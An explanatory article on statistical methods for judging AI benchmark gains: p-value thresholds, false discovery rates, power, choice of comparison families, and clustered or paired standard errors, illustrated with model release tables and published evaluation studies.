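# False discovery rates and the 0.05 threshold in claims of AI benchmark gains

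## What a 5% significance threshold and a false discovery rate each guarantee

Much of the reported progress in AI consists of benchmark gains, in which a paper or company announces that one system scored higher than a named rival or predecessor on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Some of these gains are due to chance, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks, a system's answers vary between runs, and a laboratory that makes many comparisons will find a few favourable ones even if nothing has improved. Statisticians have two standard ways to limit such errors. A significance threshold, by convention 0.05, caps the chance that a single comparison passes when there is no real improvement. The false discovery rate (FDR) is, roughly, the expected proportion of false claims among those that pass. The limit on each is usually 5%, which is one reason people confuse them.

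### One release table

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it compared the model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The OSWorld 2.0 scores below come from the release post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The other two rows come from Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications and reprinted parts of OpenAI's comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
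| DeepSWE v1.1 | programming (113 tasks) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 1.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 6.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work in a command-line terminal | 57.7% | 37.3% | 20.4 |

Each task is a benchmark item, and a score is usually the average over items. On DeepSWE the gain of 1.4 points comes to less than two tasks out of 113. (Neither score matches a whole number of tasks, so both are presumably averages over several runs.)

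Astra did better than Sol on those 113 tasks, but a customer or a competing laboratory cares about the wider set of programming tasks that DeepSWE samples. The null hypothesis, which researchers use a statistical test to try to reject, is that Astra is no better than Sol on that wider set. If it is true, the reported gain is a false lead. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to Astra if the null hypothesis were true.

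If we treat the 113 tasks as independent, count one run per model, and ignore that both models attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is roughly 5.9 points. If the models were equally good, the new one would still lead by 1.4 points or more about 41% of the time, so p is about 0.41. Averaging over runs and matching the two models task by task would both shrink the standard error, but it would have to be about seven times smaller for a 1.4-point lead to reach p = 0.05.

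By contrast, the 20.4-point gap in the Terminal-Bench row would pass with only about 32 tasks, on the same crude assumptions. Some tables also give the standard error. In its copy of Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1, Vellum lists scores on a benchmark of scientific work of 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 24.7% for Fable 5, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Even at the upper end of that range, the gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference, and luck alone would produce a lead that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

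Astra may have brought a real improvement in programming even if its p-value on DeepSWE is high, because the test may have been too weak to detect one. Power is the probability that a test detects a real gain of a given size. With 113 tasks and the rough standard error above, the power to detect a real gain of 1.4 points is about 8%. Power reaches 80%, a common design target, only for a real gain of roughly 15 points. A benchmark would need something like 12,000 tasks to have 80% power for a real gain of 1.4 points.

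Release tables also contain many comparisons. In November 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of a single model with different safeguards. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counted 15 score lines, with one of the two versions ahead of all listed competitors on 13. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found minimal gains over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and large gains on others. Laboratories also summarise such tables with loose counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, for instance, reports better results than the predecessors on "most" of its capability evaluations.

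A set of comparisons over which somebody defines and controls an error rate is a family. Suppose a laboratory tests 15 comparisons at 0.05 each, none of them has a real gain behind it, and the tests are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. (Franzen's 15 lines are not independent, since two of them score the same knowledge-work test in different ways. The 54% is an illustration, not an estimate for that table.)

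### Four outcomes and the error rates they define

Every tested comparison either has a real gain behind it or does not, and the test either accepts the claim of a gain or does not. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, give letters to the counts in the resulting table, for a family of m comparisons:

| | Claim not accepted | Claim accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
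| No real gain | U | V | m₀ |
| Real gain | T | S | m − m₀ |
| Total | m − R | R | m |

The laboratory knows m, the number of comparisons it made, and R, the number of claims it accepted, but not V, the number of those claims that are false. Each error rate is a different way to limit V without observing it.

- **Per-test error rate:** the probability that one comparison with no real gain behind it passes anyway. Accepting a claim only when p is at or below α, the chosen threshold, keeps this probability at or below α.
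- **Family-wise error rate:** the probability that V is at least 1, in other words that the family contains any false claim at all. The simplest way to hold it at α is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each comparison at α/m.
- **False discovery proportion:** V/R, the actual share of false claims among the accepted ones, counted as zero if the laboratory accepts none.
- **False discovery rate:** the expected value of that proportion over repetitions of the whole procedure, E[V/max(R,1)]. The "max" is there only to avoid dividing by zero.

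In a medical example from Benjamini and Hochberg, the number of results that pass depends heavily on the rule. A trial with 421 heart-attack patients compared a new way of giving one clot-dissolving drug with a standard regimen of another, on 15 outcomes such as bleeding and death. Nine of the 15 differences pass at p below 0.05. Three pass under the Bonferroni correction, which holds the family-wise error rate at 5%. Four pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which holds the FDR at 5% by comparing the ranked p-values with rising thresholds. The fourth is the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095), the trial's most important conclusion. Comparing a new treatment with a standard one on 15 outcomes is much like comparing a new model with an old one on 15 benchmarks.

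The FDR can never exceed the family-wise error rate, because V/R is at most 1 and is zero whenever V is zero. When many of the gains are real, the FDR is usually much easier to control, so a laboratory that controls it instead can accept more claims. When none are real, the two rates are equal. If a laboratory's changes all do nothing and it controls its FDR at 5%, it accepts no claims in at least 95 repetitions out of 100. In the others, every claim it accepts is false. V/R is therefore either 0 or 1 in each repetition, and its average is at most 5%.

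Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging the false share of discoveries over only those repetitions in which something passes. They rejected this because the average is always 1 when no gain is real, so no procedure can control it. They proved instead that if the tests are independent, BH at level q keeps the FDR at or below q·m₀/m, and therefore at or below q. This holds however many of the gains are real and however large they are, so the user does not need to know m₀.

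### From the threshold to the share of false claims

The per-test error rate is the probability that a comparison with no real gain passes the test. To calculate what share of accepted claims are false, we also need the test's power and the base rate of no gain, π₀, which is the share of all tested changes that bring no real improvement.

Suppose a field tests N changes, each once and at threshold α, and reports every one that passes. Of these, π₀·N bring no improvement, and a fraction α of them pass by luck, which makes π₀·α·N false claims. The remaining (1 − π₀)·N are real improvements, and the tests detect a fraction of them equal to the power, which makes (1 − π₀)·power·N true claims. Dividing the false claims by all the accepted ones, N cancels:

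false share = π₀·α / (π₀·α + (1 − π₀)·power)

For 1,000 tested changes at α = 0.05, this gives:

| π₀ | Power | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 25 | 400 | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |

The threshold is the same in every row, but the share of accepted claims that are false changes. In the first row, where half the changes work and the tests have high power, the share happens to be near 5%, so someone who considered only that case could keep believing that p below 0.05 means 5% of claims are false. If nine changes in ten do nothing and power is still high, more than a third of accepted claims are false. If half the changes work but the tests have low power, there are as many false claims as in the first row but fewer true ones, so the share rises to 20%. With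 both problems, π₀ at 0.9 and power at 0.2, it is 69%.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a version of this calculation that is easy to do mentally. The odds that a change is a real improvement, as judged before the test, are multiplied by power/α. At α = 0.05, the multiplier is 16 with 80% power but only 4 with 20% power. With 80% power, odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, so 9 of every 25 accepted claims are expected to be false, which is the 36% in the table. At that power, an accepted claim is more likely true than false if the odds before the test were better than 1 to 16.

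AI research probably spans several of these rows, though it is hard to say which. A new generation of a model, trained with far more computation, is very likely better at most things, so the last row may describe it well. A research group that tests dozens of small changes to a training method, each on a benchmark with a hundred or so items, could easily have a π₀ of 0.9 and low power. In both cases, a p-value of 0.04 means that a result at least as extreme would occur 4% of the time if there were no real improvement, but the claimed gain is much less likely to be real in the second.

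The formula makes two simplifications that bias its estimate of the false share in opposite directions. It assumes that every change without a real gain passes with probability α. A system that is actually worse than its comparator passes less often, so this assumption makes the estimate too high. The formula also leaves out selective reporting, which makes the estimate too low. If a team scores several versions and publishes the best, a change that does nothing has more than a 5% chance of producing a reported gain.

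### Two meanings of "false discovery rate"

People use FDR for both the quantity that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls within a family of tests and the share of false claims in a body of published work. In a small example, the two differ by a factor of eight even though nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 research groups each test one change on one benchmark, and 900 of the changes do nothing. Each group treats its single comparison as a family and applies BH at 5%, which for one p-value means accepting the claim if p is at or below 0.05. At 80% power, 45 groups accept a false claim and 80 accept a true one. The false discovery proportion is 1 for the 45 groups and 0 for the other 955, including the 875 that accepted nothing. The average over all groups is 4.5%, so the guarantee holds. Yet 36% of the 125 announced gains are false, and a reader sees only those gains, because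 the groups that lower the average by finding nothing do not appear in the literature.

So control of the FDR paper by paper does not cap the false share across papers. The guarantee belongs to a procedure and a family that somebody has defined in advance, and it holds without any knowledge of π₀. The share in a literature is an unknown fact about the world, and it depends on π₀, on power and on what researchers chose to publish. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, call this second quantity the "science-wise" false discovery rate and try to estimate it from published p-values. (They write π₀ for the false share among the reported results themselves, which invites confusion with the base rate among all tested changes.)

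The two meanings also have separate histories. In 1989 the statistician Branko Soric called a rejected null hypothesis a "statistical discovery" and warned that a large part of such discoveries might be wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg took the name from him, but they aimed to control the proportion of wrong discoveries with a procedure. One use they had in mind was screening, such as testing chemicals that might become drugs, where researchers want many candidates but too many "false leads" would burden the follow-up experiments.

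That problem soon arose on a very large scale in genomics, where new instruments let researchers measure thousands of genes at once, often in a small number of patients. If a laboratory tests 10,000 genes at 0.05 and none of them matters, about 500 pass. Under the Bonferroni correction, each gene needs p below 0.000005, and most of the real effects fail too. Controlling the FDR gave geneticists a shortlist with a tolerable proportion of errors, which they could check in further experiments. Jager and Leek note that a study of this kind has the p-values of all its tests, while a reader of published work sees mostly the ones below 0.05. Readers of AI papers usually lack the full set too.

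Ioannidis (2005) made the argument about whole literatures famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. His formula is the one above in different notation, starting from the odds that a tested relationship is real, (1 − π₀)/π₀, and giving the share of claimed findings that are true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces the model to the interpretation of diagnostic tests, where a positive result for a rare disease is often a false alarm. Ioannidis gives the example of a study that tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia, of which ten are truly linked. At 60% power and a threshold of 0.05, six true links pass along with about 5,000 false ones. He then adds a term for bias, meaning anything in the design, analysis or reporting that turns a negative result into a positive one. He thought fields were prone to bias if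 their methods of analysis were still experimental and "only 'best' results are reported", and he gave artificial intelligence as his example.

Ioannidis's title is stronger than his formula supports, because the formula's result depends on the assumed π₀, power and bias. In a reply with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that a p-value alone does not give the probability of a hypothesis, and that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they find his proof partly circular, because his model severely limits how much evidence any study can provide. The same caution applies to benchmark gains, because the formula treats all results below 0.05 alike, so a gap of four standard errors counts no more than one that barely passed. The formula describes the average accepted claim, and the strongest claims in a table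 deserve more belief than that average.

Benjamini and Hochberg advised choosing the error rate by what depends on the result. If a laboratory compares several candidate systems with the current one and picks a single winner from those that pass, one false claim can spoil the decision, so it is natural to control the family-wise error rate. If a table of 15 benchmarks supports the general conclusion that a new model is better, one false row does little harm, and controlling the FDR is enough. A journal's situation is somewhat different from both, because it publishes gains from many laboratories and its readers want to know how many of them to believe.

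The rules also differ in what researchers must disclose. An editor can apply the 0.05 threshold to a single result without other information, but the p-value is valid only if the result was not chosen as the best of many tries. To control an FDR, the editor needs the complete list of comparisons in the family. To limit the share of published findings that are false, the editor needs a rough estimate of how often tested changes work, which is hard to get because laboratories rarely publish their failures.

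## Deciding what counts as a gain and which comparisons belong together

Before testing a benchmark gain, a laboratory has to define "better", which sets the null hypothesis. It also has to choose which comparisons belong to the family over which it controls errors. Either choice can determine whether a gain passes the test, even with the same scores.

### Four meanings of "better"

| Claim about the new system | The gain is a false lead if |
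|---|---|
| Better on these exact items | the lead would vanish over many runs on the same items |
| Better on the tasks the items sample (the usual meaning) | the system is no better on average over that wider set |
| Better on most tasks | it does better on half of them or fewer |
| Better by a useful margin | its true gain is smaller than the margin |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the exact questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", on the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of benchmark accuracy vary only because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and a laboratory can average out this variation by running the benchmark many times. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend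 on which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and more runs don't reduce that variation. Error bars for generalized accuracy are therefore wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out.

The wider set of tasks needs a definition too. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 code repositories. One entry, Live-SWE-agent with a Claude model, solved 79.2% of the problems, and another, TRAE, solved 78.8%. If each repository counts equally, instead of each problem, TRAE leads by 78.0% to 76.8%. (The error bars on the reweighted scores are about 15 points wide, so the data do not establish that lead either.)

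A system can also have a higher average than another and still lose to it on most tasks. Suppose it scores 20 points higher on each of two tasks and 1 point lower on each of eight others. Its average is then 3.2 points higher. With thousands of items per task, that difference would be statistically significant, but the claim that the system is "better on most tasks" would still be false.

Researchers often suggest the broader claim by calling a system "state of the art". In 2025 the phrase appeared in the abstracts of between 20% and 41% of the accepted papers at each of six large AI conferences, according to Oh (2026), in *Position*. To see how often such a claim would hold up, Oh took ten public leaderboards, covering language, speech, images, video, tabular data and time series, and compared every pair among the top 20 models on each (the top 14 on two of them). A pair is fragile if the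 model with the better average falls short on at least one of three measures:

- **Effect size:** the average gain across tasks, divided by the standard deviation of the gains, is 0.2 or less.
- **Win rate:** the model wins on 60% of the tasks or fewer.
- **Breakdown point:** removing 20% of the tasks or fewer is enough to reverse the ranking.

Of the 1,702 pairs, 891 (52%) are fragile. The rate runs from 39% on a leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to 75% on one for forecasting time series. It is below half on four of the ten, including both of the language-model leaderboards. Close to the top it is higher: on MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models are fragile, but only 20% among the top 60. Adding tasks did not help, since the rate on MMLU was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. Lowering the win-rate threshold to half of the tasks leaves the rates between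 35% and 75%. (Oh writes that they stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with lenient thresholds, which cannot be right, because four are below half at the default ones.)

This does not mean that 52% of these leads are false. Oh explicitly does not argue that failing a measure disqualifies a claim, and the system that gained 20 points on two tasks would fail on win rate and breakdown point even though its average gain is real. A fragile lead can also be statistically significant. On the forecasting leaderboard where 75% of pairs are fragile, 65% of pairs differ at p below 0.05, so at least 36 of the 91 pairs are both.

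### Why an exact tie is a poor null hypothesis

In many standard tests, the null hypothesis is that two systems are exactly equal. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, quotes the statistician John Tukey's objection that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place". Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, likewise rarely believe that such a null hypothesis is strictly true. The objection applies well to AI models, because two models with different weights and training data are unlikely to have exactly the same success rate over all programming tasks.

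With a large enough benchmark, a statistical test would therefore reject equality for almost any pair. Under the rough assumptions used above for DeepSWE, about 2.4 million tasks would give 80% power to detect a gain of 0.1 points, which few customers would notice. If exact ties never occur, every rejection of equality is correct, so the false discovery rate is zero however misleading the claims are.

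An exact tie is more plausible between two training methods than between two trained models. If a change to the training code does nothing, a new training run with a different random seed will still produce a model slightly better or worse than the old one, but the two methods are equal when averaged over many seeds. Williams (2026) also distinguishes between training methods and trained models in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*.

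The objection largely does not apply to the null hypothesis that the new system is *no better* than its comparator, because that hypothesis also covers every system that is worse. A laboratory may still want to exclude gains that are real but too small to matter.

### Requiring a minimum gain

Testing whether a gain exceeds a margin can exclude gains too small to matter. Williams gives 1 percentage point of accuracy as an example of a difference that might be practically equivalent to none, but adds that this depends on the starting point. A rise from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors, while a rise from 75% to 76% removes a twenty-fifth.

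Suppose a new model leads by 3 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

| Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|
| The true gain is zero or less | 0.006 |
| The true gain is 1 point or less | 0.048 |
| The true gain is 2 points or less | 0.20 |

The result barely passes with a margin of 1 point and fails with a margin of 2. A true improvement of 1.5 points counts as a real gain in the first two rows but as a false lead in the third, so raising the margin also raises the base rate of no gain.

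Some authors use weaker margin rules. Huang requires a 95% interval that excludes zero and an *observed* gain of at least 2 points. The model in the table passes, since its interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Williams recommends a Bayesian rule that requires, for example, a 95% probability that the *true* gain exceeds the margin. With a 2-point margin and no prior information, that probability is only about 80%, so the model fails.

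### Counting errors of direction

Another option keeps zero as the dividing line but counts only mistakes about which system is better. Gelman and colleagues call these Type S (sign) errors, and badly wrong estimates of size Type M (magnitude) errors. In *Bayesian Statistics Then and Now* (2010), Gelman prefers these two concepts to the false discovery rate, which rests on a hypothesis-testing framework that he finds "more trouble than it's worth". The disagreement matters less for one-sided claims of improvement because, if exact ties do not happen, a false lead is a Type S error, meaning a reported gain for a system that is actually worse.

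Such errors are much more common when power is low. Suppose changes to a model are equally likely to raise or lower its true score by 1.4 points, and a laboratory tests each one on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, where the standard error is about 5.9 points. At the 0.05 threshold, about 8% of the good changes and 3% of the bad ones pass, so 27% of the accepted gains are in the wrong direction. A measured gain must also be at least 9.7 points to pass, which is about seven times the true size. If the standard error were 1 point, only 0.3% of accepted gains would be in the wrong direction.

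Card and colleagues describe the same pattern for language-processing systems in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). Type S errors become more likely when test sets are smaller, true differences are smaller, and the systems agree on fewer items. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) measured these errors for search engines. With 50 search topics and a small true difference, 9.5% of comparisons were significant, and about 7% of those favored the worse system.

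Stephens defines an error rate of this kind for individual results, called the local false sign rate. It is the probability, given the data, that we would be wrong about the direction of an effect if we had to name one. To calculate it, his method first estimates the distribution of true effects from all the comparisons together. If the result is a 95% probability that a new model is better, 3% that it is exactly equal and 2% that it is worse, the local false sign rate is 5%, the probability that the new model is equal or worse. The local false discovery rate is the probability of an exact tie, which is 3%.

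The false sign rate is also easier to estimate. Data can never distinguish an exact tie from a minuscule difference, so we can put an upper limit on the share of exact ties but not a lower one. If two models get the same score, the probability that they are truly tied could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on what we assume about that share. Whatever we assume, the probability of naming the wrong direction is at least one half. However, the method needs many comparisons to estimate the distribution of effects, which is a drawback for benchmark tables. Stephens tested it on simulated sets of 1,000, while a release table may have 15.

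### How the family changes the verdict

Suppose a new model beats its predecessor on a programming benchmark with p = 0.01. The laboratory ran ten programming benchmarks, and five of them, including this one, have p-values of 0.01 or less. If the model were no better on any of the ten, we would expect 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 results this low by luck. That is 2% of the five, so the result passes at an FDR limit of 5%. (The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in effect makes this comparison.)

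If the family is instead the whole release, it includes 40 more benchmarks, of which one has a p-value of 0.01 or less and the rest are above 0.05. We would expect 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 results at or below 0.01 by luck, which is 8% of the six observed, so the same programming result now fails.

In real data too, whether a difference passes can depend on how many comparisons are in the family. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs pass at 0.05 when tested singly, and three still pass after the Bonferroni correction. Under a second, equally defensible method of computing the p-values, one of the three has p = 0.0034 and misses the cutoff of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. It would have passed in a family of 14 pairs, where the cutoff is 0.05/14 = 0.0036.

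Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, examined a published table of nine models' MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking fail at a family-wise error rate of 5%, although each would pass alone, with a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The family here is all 36 pairs, because a ranking of nine models implies a claim about every pair, whether or not anyone highlights it. (Only total scores were public. Matching the models question by question would probably give smaller p-values.)

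### A table, a release, a benchmark or a journal

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) explains that the right family of comparisons depends on the statement a researcher wants to make. For benchmark gains, there are at least four possible families.

A single table is the easiest family to check, because readers can count its rows, and it suits a claim about a group of similar benchmarks. But authors decide what goes into a table and can split a long one in two. Under the Bonferroni correction, splitting a family in half doubles the permitted error. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, shows that splitting affects FDR control less, because the FDR is a proportion. If it is at most 5% in each part, it is usually at most about 5% in the whole. This does not hold if each part has very few expected discoveries. The 1,000 research groups in the earlier example,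 with one comparison each, are an extreme case. A table of five or ten benchmarks is closer to that case than to the thousands of measurements that Efron had in mind.

Treating the whole release as one family fits the usual announcement that a new model is better overall, and authors gain nothing by moving weak results to another table. But it mixes unlike comparisons. Efron analyzed brain scans comparing six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. With all locations in one family and an FDR limit of 10%, 198 passed. With the front and back halves as separate families, 281 passed in the front and none in the back, where nine had passed in the combined analysis. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) describes how, in a pooled analysis, groups with few real effects can exceed the error limit while groups with many lose power. If a new model is much better at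 programming and unchanged in medicine, its programming results make it easier for a lucky medical result to pass, and a laboratory could exploit this by adding comparisons it expects to win easily.

A family could also consist of all the gains reported on one benchmark in a year. Readers do compare laboratories this way, and when a benchmark attracts hundreds of attempts, some will show gains by chance. But no laboratory knows its competitors' p-values when it publishes, and a result from March could lose its significance because of what others post in November, unless the rule is designed for families that grow over time.

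To directly control the share of false gains that a journal publishes, the family of comparisons must span the whole journal. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) separates three goals: limiting errors within each family, on average over the families selected for attention, and over all discoveries pooled together. Papers that each control their own FDR achieve the first but not necessarily the others. With a journal-wide family, however, an author's result can fail to reach significance because of unrelated papers, and the editor sees only the comparisons that authors submit.

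Gelman and colleagues prefer not to correct for the size of the family. They estimate all the effects in one model that pulls each estimate toward the average, most strongly where the data are noisy, so a single lucky gain shrinks. This gives better estimates of size than a list of passes and failures, but someone still has to choose which comparisons go into the model, because they determine that average.

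### Why both choices must come before the results

An error guarantee holds only if the laboratory fixed the family of comparisons in advance. In the earlier example of 15 independent comparisons with no real gains, a Bonferroni correction over all 15 gives a 5% chance of at least one false claim. Splitting them into three families of five and correcting each separately raises that chance to 14%. If the laboratory waits for the results and then presents the best one as its own family, the chance is 54%, the same as with no correction.

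This can happen without cheating, because several families may look reasonable once the data are in. Efron calls his own division of the brain into halves somewhat arbitrary. Most of the 198 pooled findings lay near one band toward the front, where the measurements were generally higher. When he analysed the 1,956 locations in that band separately, and used them to estimate what "no difference" looks like there, none passed.

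A laboratory that names two models in advance can compare them without correcting for other pairs. A claim to have the best model on a leaderboard does need that correction, as Huang argues, because the winner is picked from all the comparisons. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, five of the 45 pairs show a clear difference when tested one at a time, but none do when all 45 are corrected as one family.

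A laboratory can also choose a definition of "better" that suits its results. If it saw a 3-point lead with a standard error of 1.2 points, it would be tempted to set the required margin at 1 point instead of 2, and if it lost on most tasks, it would be tempted to report the average. It can prevent this by recording the claim, the margin, the comparators and the full list of benchmarks in the family before it scores the new model.

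## Computing a p-value when benchmark items are not independent

Procedures that control the false discovery rate are guaranteed to work only if the p-values they use are valid. A p-value is valid if, whenever the new system is no better, the p-value falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. The usual formulas can produce invalid p-values on benchmarks because they treat items as independent even when several are close variations of one another.

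### Comparing two models item by item

When two models answer the same items, a laboratory can subtract the old model's score from the new model's on each item. If answers are either right or wrong, the difference is +1 where only the new model is right, −1 where only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is the gain, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired formula because hard items tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels.

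Suppose the old model scores 70% on 500 items and the new one scores 72%, a gain of ten items. The p-value depends on how many items one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

| | They disagree on 20 items | They disagree on 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model is right | 15 | 55 |
| Only the old model is right | 5 | 45 |
| Standard error of the gain | 0.89 points | 2.00 points |
| p-value from the standard error | 0.012 | 0.16 |
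| p-value from the exact sign test | 0.021 | 0.18 |

The exact sign test ignores the items that both models got right or both got wrong, since these don't favor either. If the models are equally good, each remaining item is like a coin toss. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, and the probability of 55 or more in 100 is 18%. So the same 2-point gain is significant with 20 disagreements and far from significant with 100. (McNemar's test, which Williams reviews, is a large-sample approximation to the same comparison.)

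If the laboratory had used only the two total scores, the standard error would be 2.9 points and p would be 0.24, regardless of the number of disagreements. That calculation is usually safe but wastes data, because models tend to succeed on the same items and ignoring this makes the p-value too large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) studied 40 comparisons among five small open models and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

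The benefit depends on how closely the two models' item scores are correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. In the example, 100 disagreements correspond to a correlation of 0.52, and 20 disagreements correspond to 0.90. The higher correlation is more plausible for closely related models, such as two versions of one model. A reader who sees only "72% against 70%" cannot tell these cases apart, so a laboratory should also publish how many items each model got right that the other got wrong.

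The choice among paired tests matters much less. Kotawala simulated five of them on 500 items, and all had false-positive rates within about 1 percentage point of the intended 5%. The exact test was slightly conservative, with a typical power of 76%, compared with 79% for the approximate McNemar test. Their p-values can still fall on opposite sides of 0.05. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 items, a 0.46-point gap between two open models has a two-sided p-value of 0.049 with the approximate test and 0.054 with the exact one.

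### Items that share a source

All these tests assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain clusters of related items. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. GSM-Symbolic contains many versions of a problem, generated from one template, and the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a few code repositories.

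Suppose the 500 items in the example are ten questions on each of 50 passages, and the models disagree on 20 items. If those 20 items belong to 20 different passages, they are close to 20 separate pieces of evidence. If instead the new model won five items on each of three passages and lost five on a fourth, the count is still 15 to 5 and the sign test still gives a p-value of 0.021, but only four passages distinguish the models.

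Miller accounts for this with a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data of this kind:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ within the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

Here dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference. The formula sums the deviations within each cluster and then squares each sum, so deviations in the same direction add up and those in opposite directions cancel. If the 20 disagreements are on different passages, the clustered standard error is 0.85 points, almost the same as the ordinary 0.89. If they are concentrated on four passages, it is 1.98 points and p rises from 0.012 to 0.16.

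Even 0.16 is probably too low, because the formula relies on having many informative clusters. An exact test that treats each passage as one coin toss has only four tosses. If the models were equally good, a result at least as favorable as three passages to one would occur 5 times in 16, so p is 0.31.

A simpler formula, from survey sampling, predicts the size of the correction. If each cluster has m items and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same cluster, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

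design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Clustering makes no difference when ρ is 0, and each cluster counts as a single item when ρ is 1. In the example with four informative passages, the design effect is 4.95 and ρ is about 0.44, but a much smaller correlation would be enough to overturn the result. The table applies the formula to the gain with 15 wins and 5 losses, in clusters of ten. The last column gives the probability that a change with no real benefit would pass at 0.05 if the laboratory ignored the clusters.

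| ρ | Design effect | Standard error | Correct p-value | False-positive rate if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 points | 0.012 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.031 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.23 | 0.052 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.49 | 0.090 | 16% |
| 0.44 | 4.95 | 1.98 | 0.16 | 23% |

The correction varies widely across real benchmarks. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM figure implies a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of a problem.

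Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two other benchmarks. For one small mathematics model, it was 0.74 between GSM-Symbolic problems from the same template. The correlation between SWE-bench tasks from the same repository was only about 0.037. The mathematics model's score on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. The standard deviation was 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates, and ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score 51% of the time.

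These figures are for a single model's score, but a claimed gain depends on the difference between two models' scores. Pairing the scores by item also removes some of the clustering, because a difficult passage usually lowers both. On SWE-bench, the correlation within repositories fell to about 0.012 once Qiu removed the effect of task difficulty. Pairing cannot remove a tendency for one model to do better on particular passages or repositories, so a laboratory should calculate the clustered standard error from the paired differences.

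### Whether subjects are clusters

A very small correlation can matter if the clusters are large. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. Kotawala compared models ranked next to each other among ten and found that the typical correlation between score differences on questions in the same subject was 0.001, but the typical design effect was 1.9.

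The design effect was much larger for some pairs. The fifth-ranked model led the sixth by 1.9 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.00006 if all questions are treated as independent. The design effect for this pair was 6.7, which reduces the lead from about 4.0 standard errors to about 1.6 and raises p to roughly 0.12. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if it is less than about 2.8 standard errors, a stricter standard than significance at 0.05. Four of the nine gaps between neighboring models are unresolved if questions are treated as independent, and six are unresolved if they are clustered by subject. Assigning questions to 14 groups at random brought the number back to four, so the increase comes from real differences between subjects.

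Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ran a similar check on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, still resampled the other five benchmarks item by item, and recalculated z, the lead divided by its standard error.

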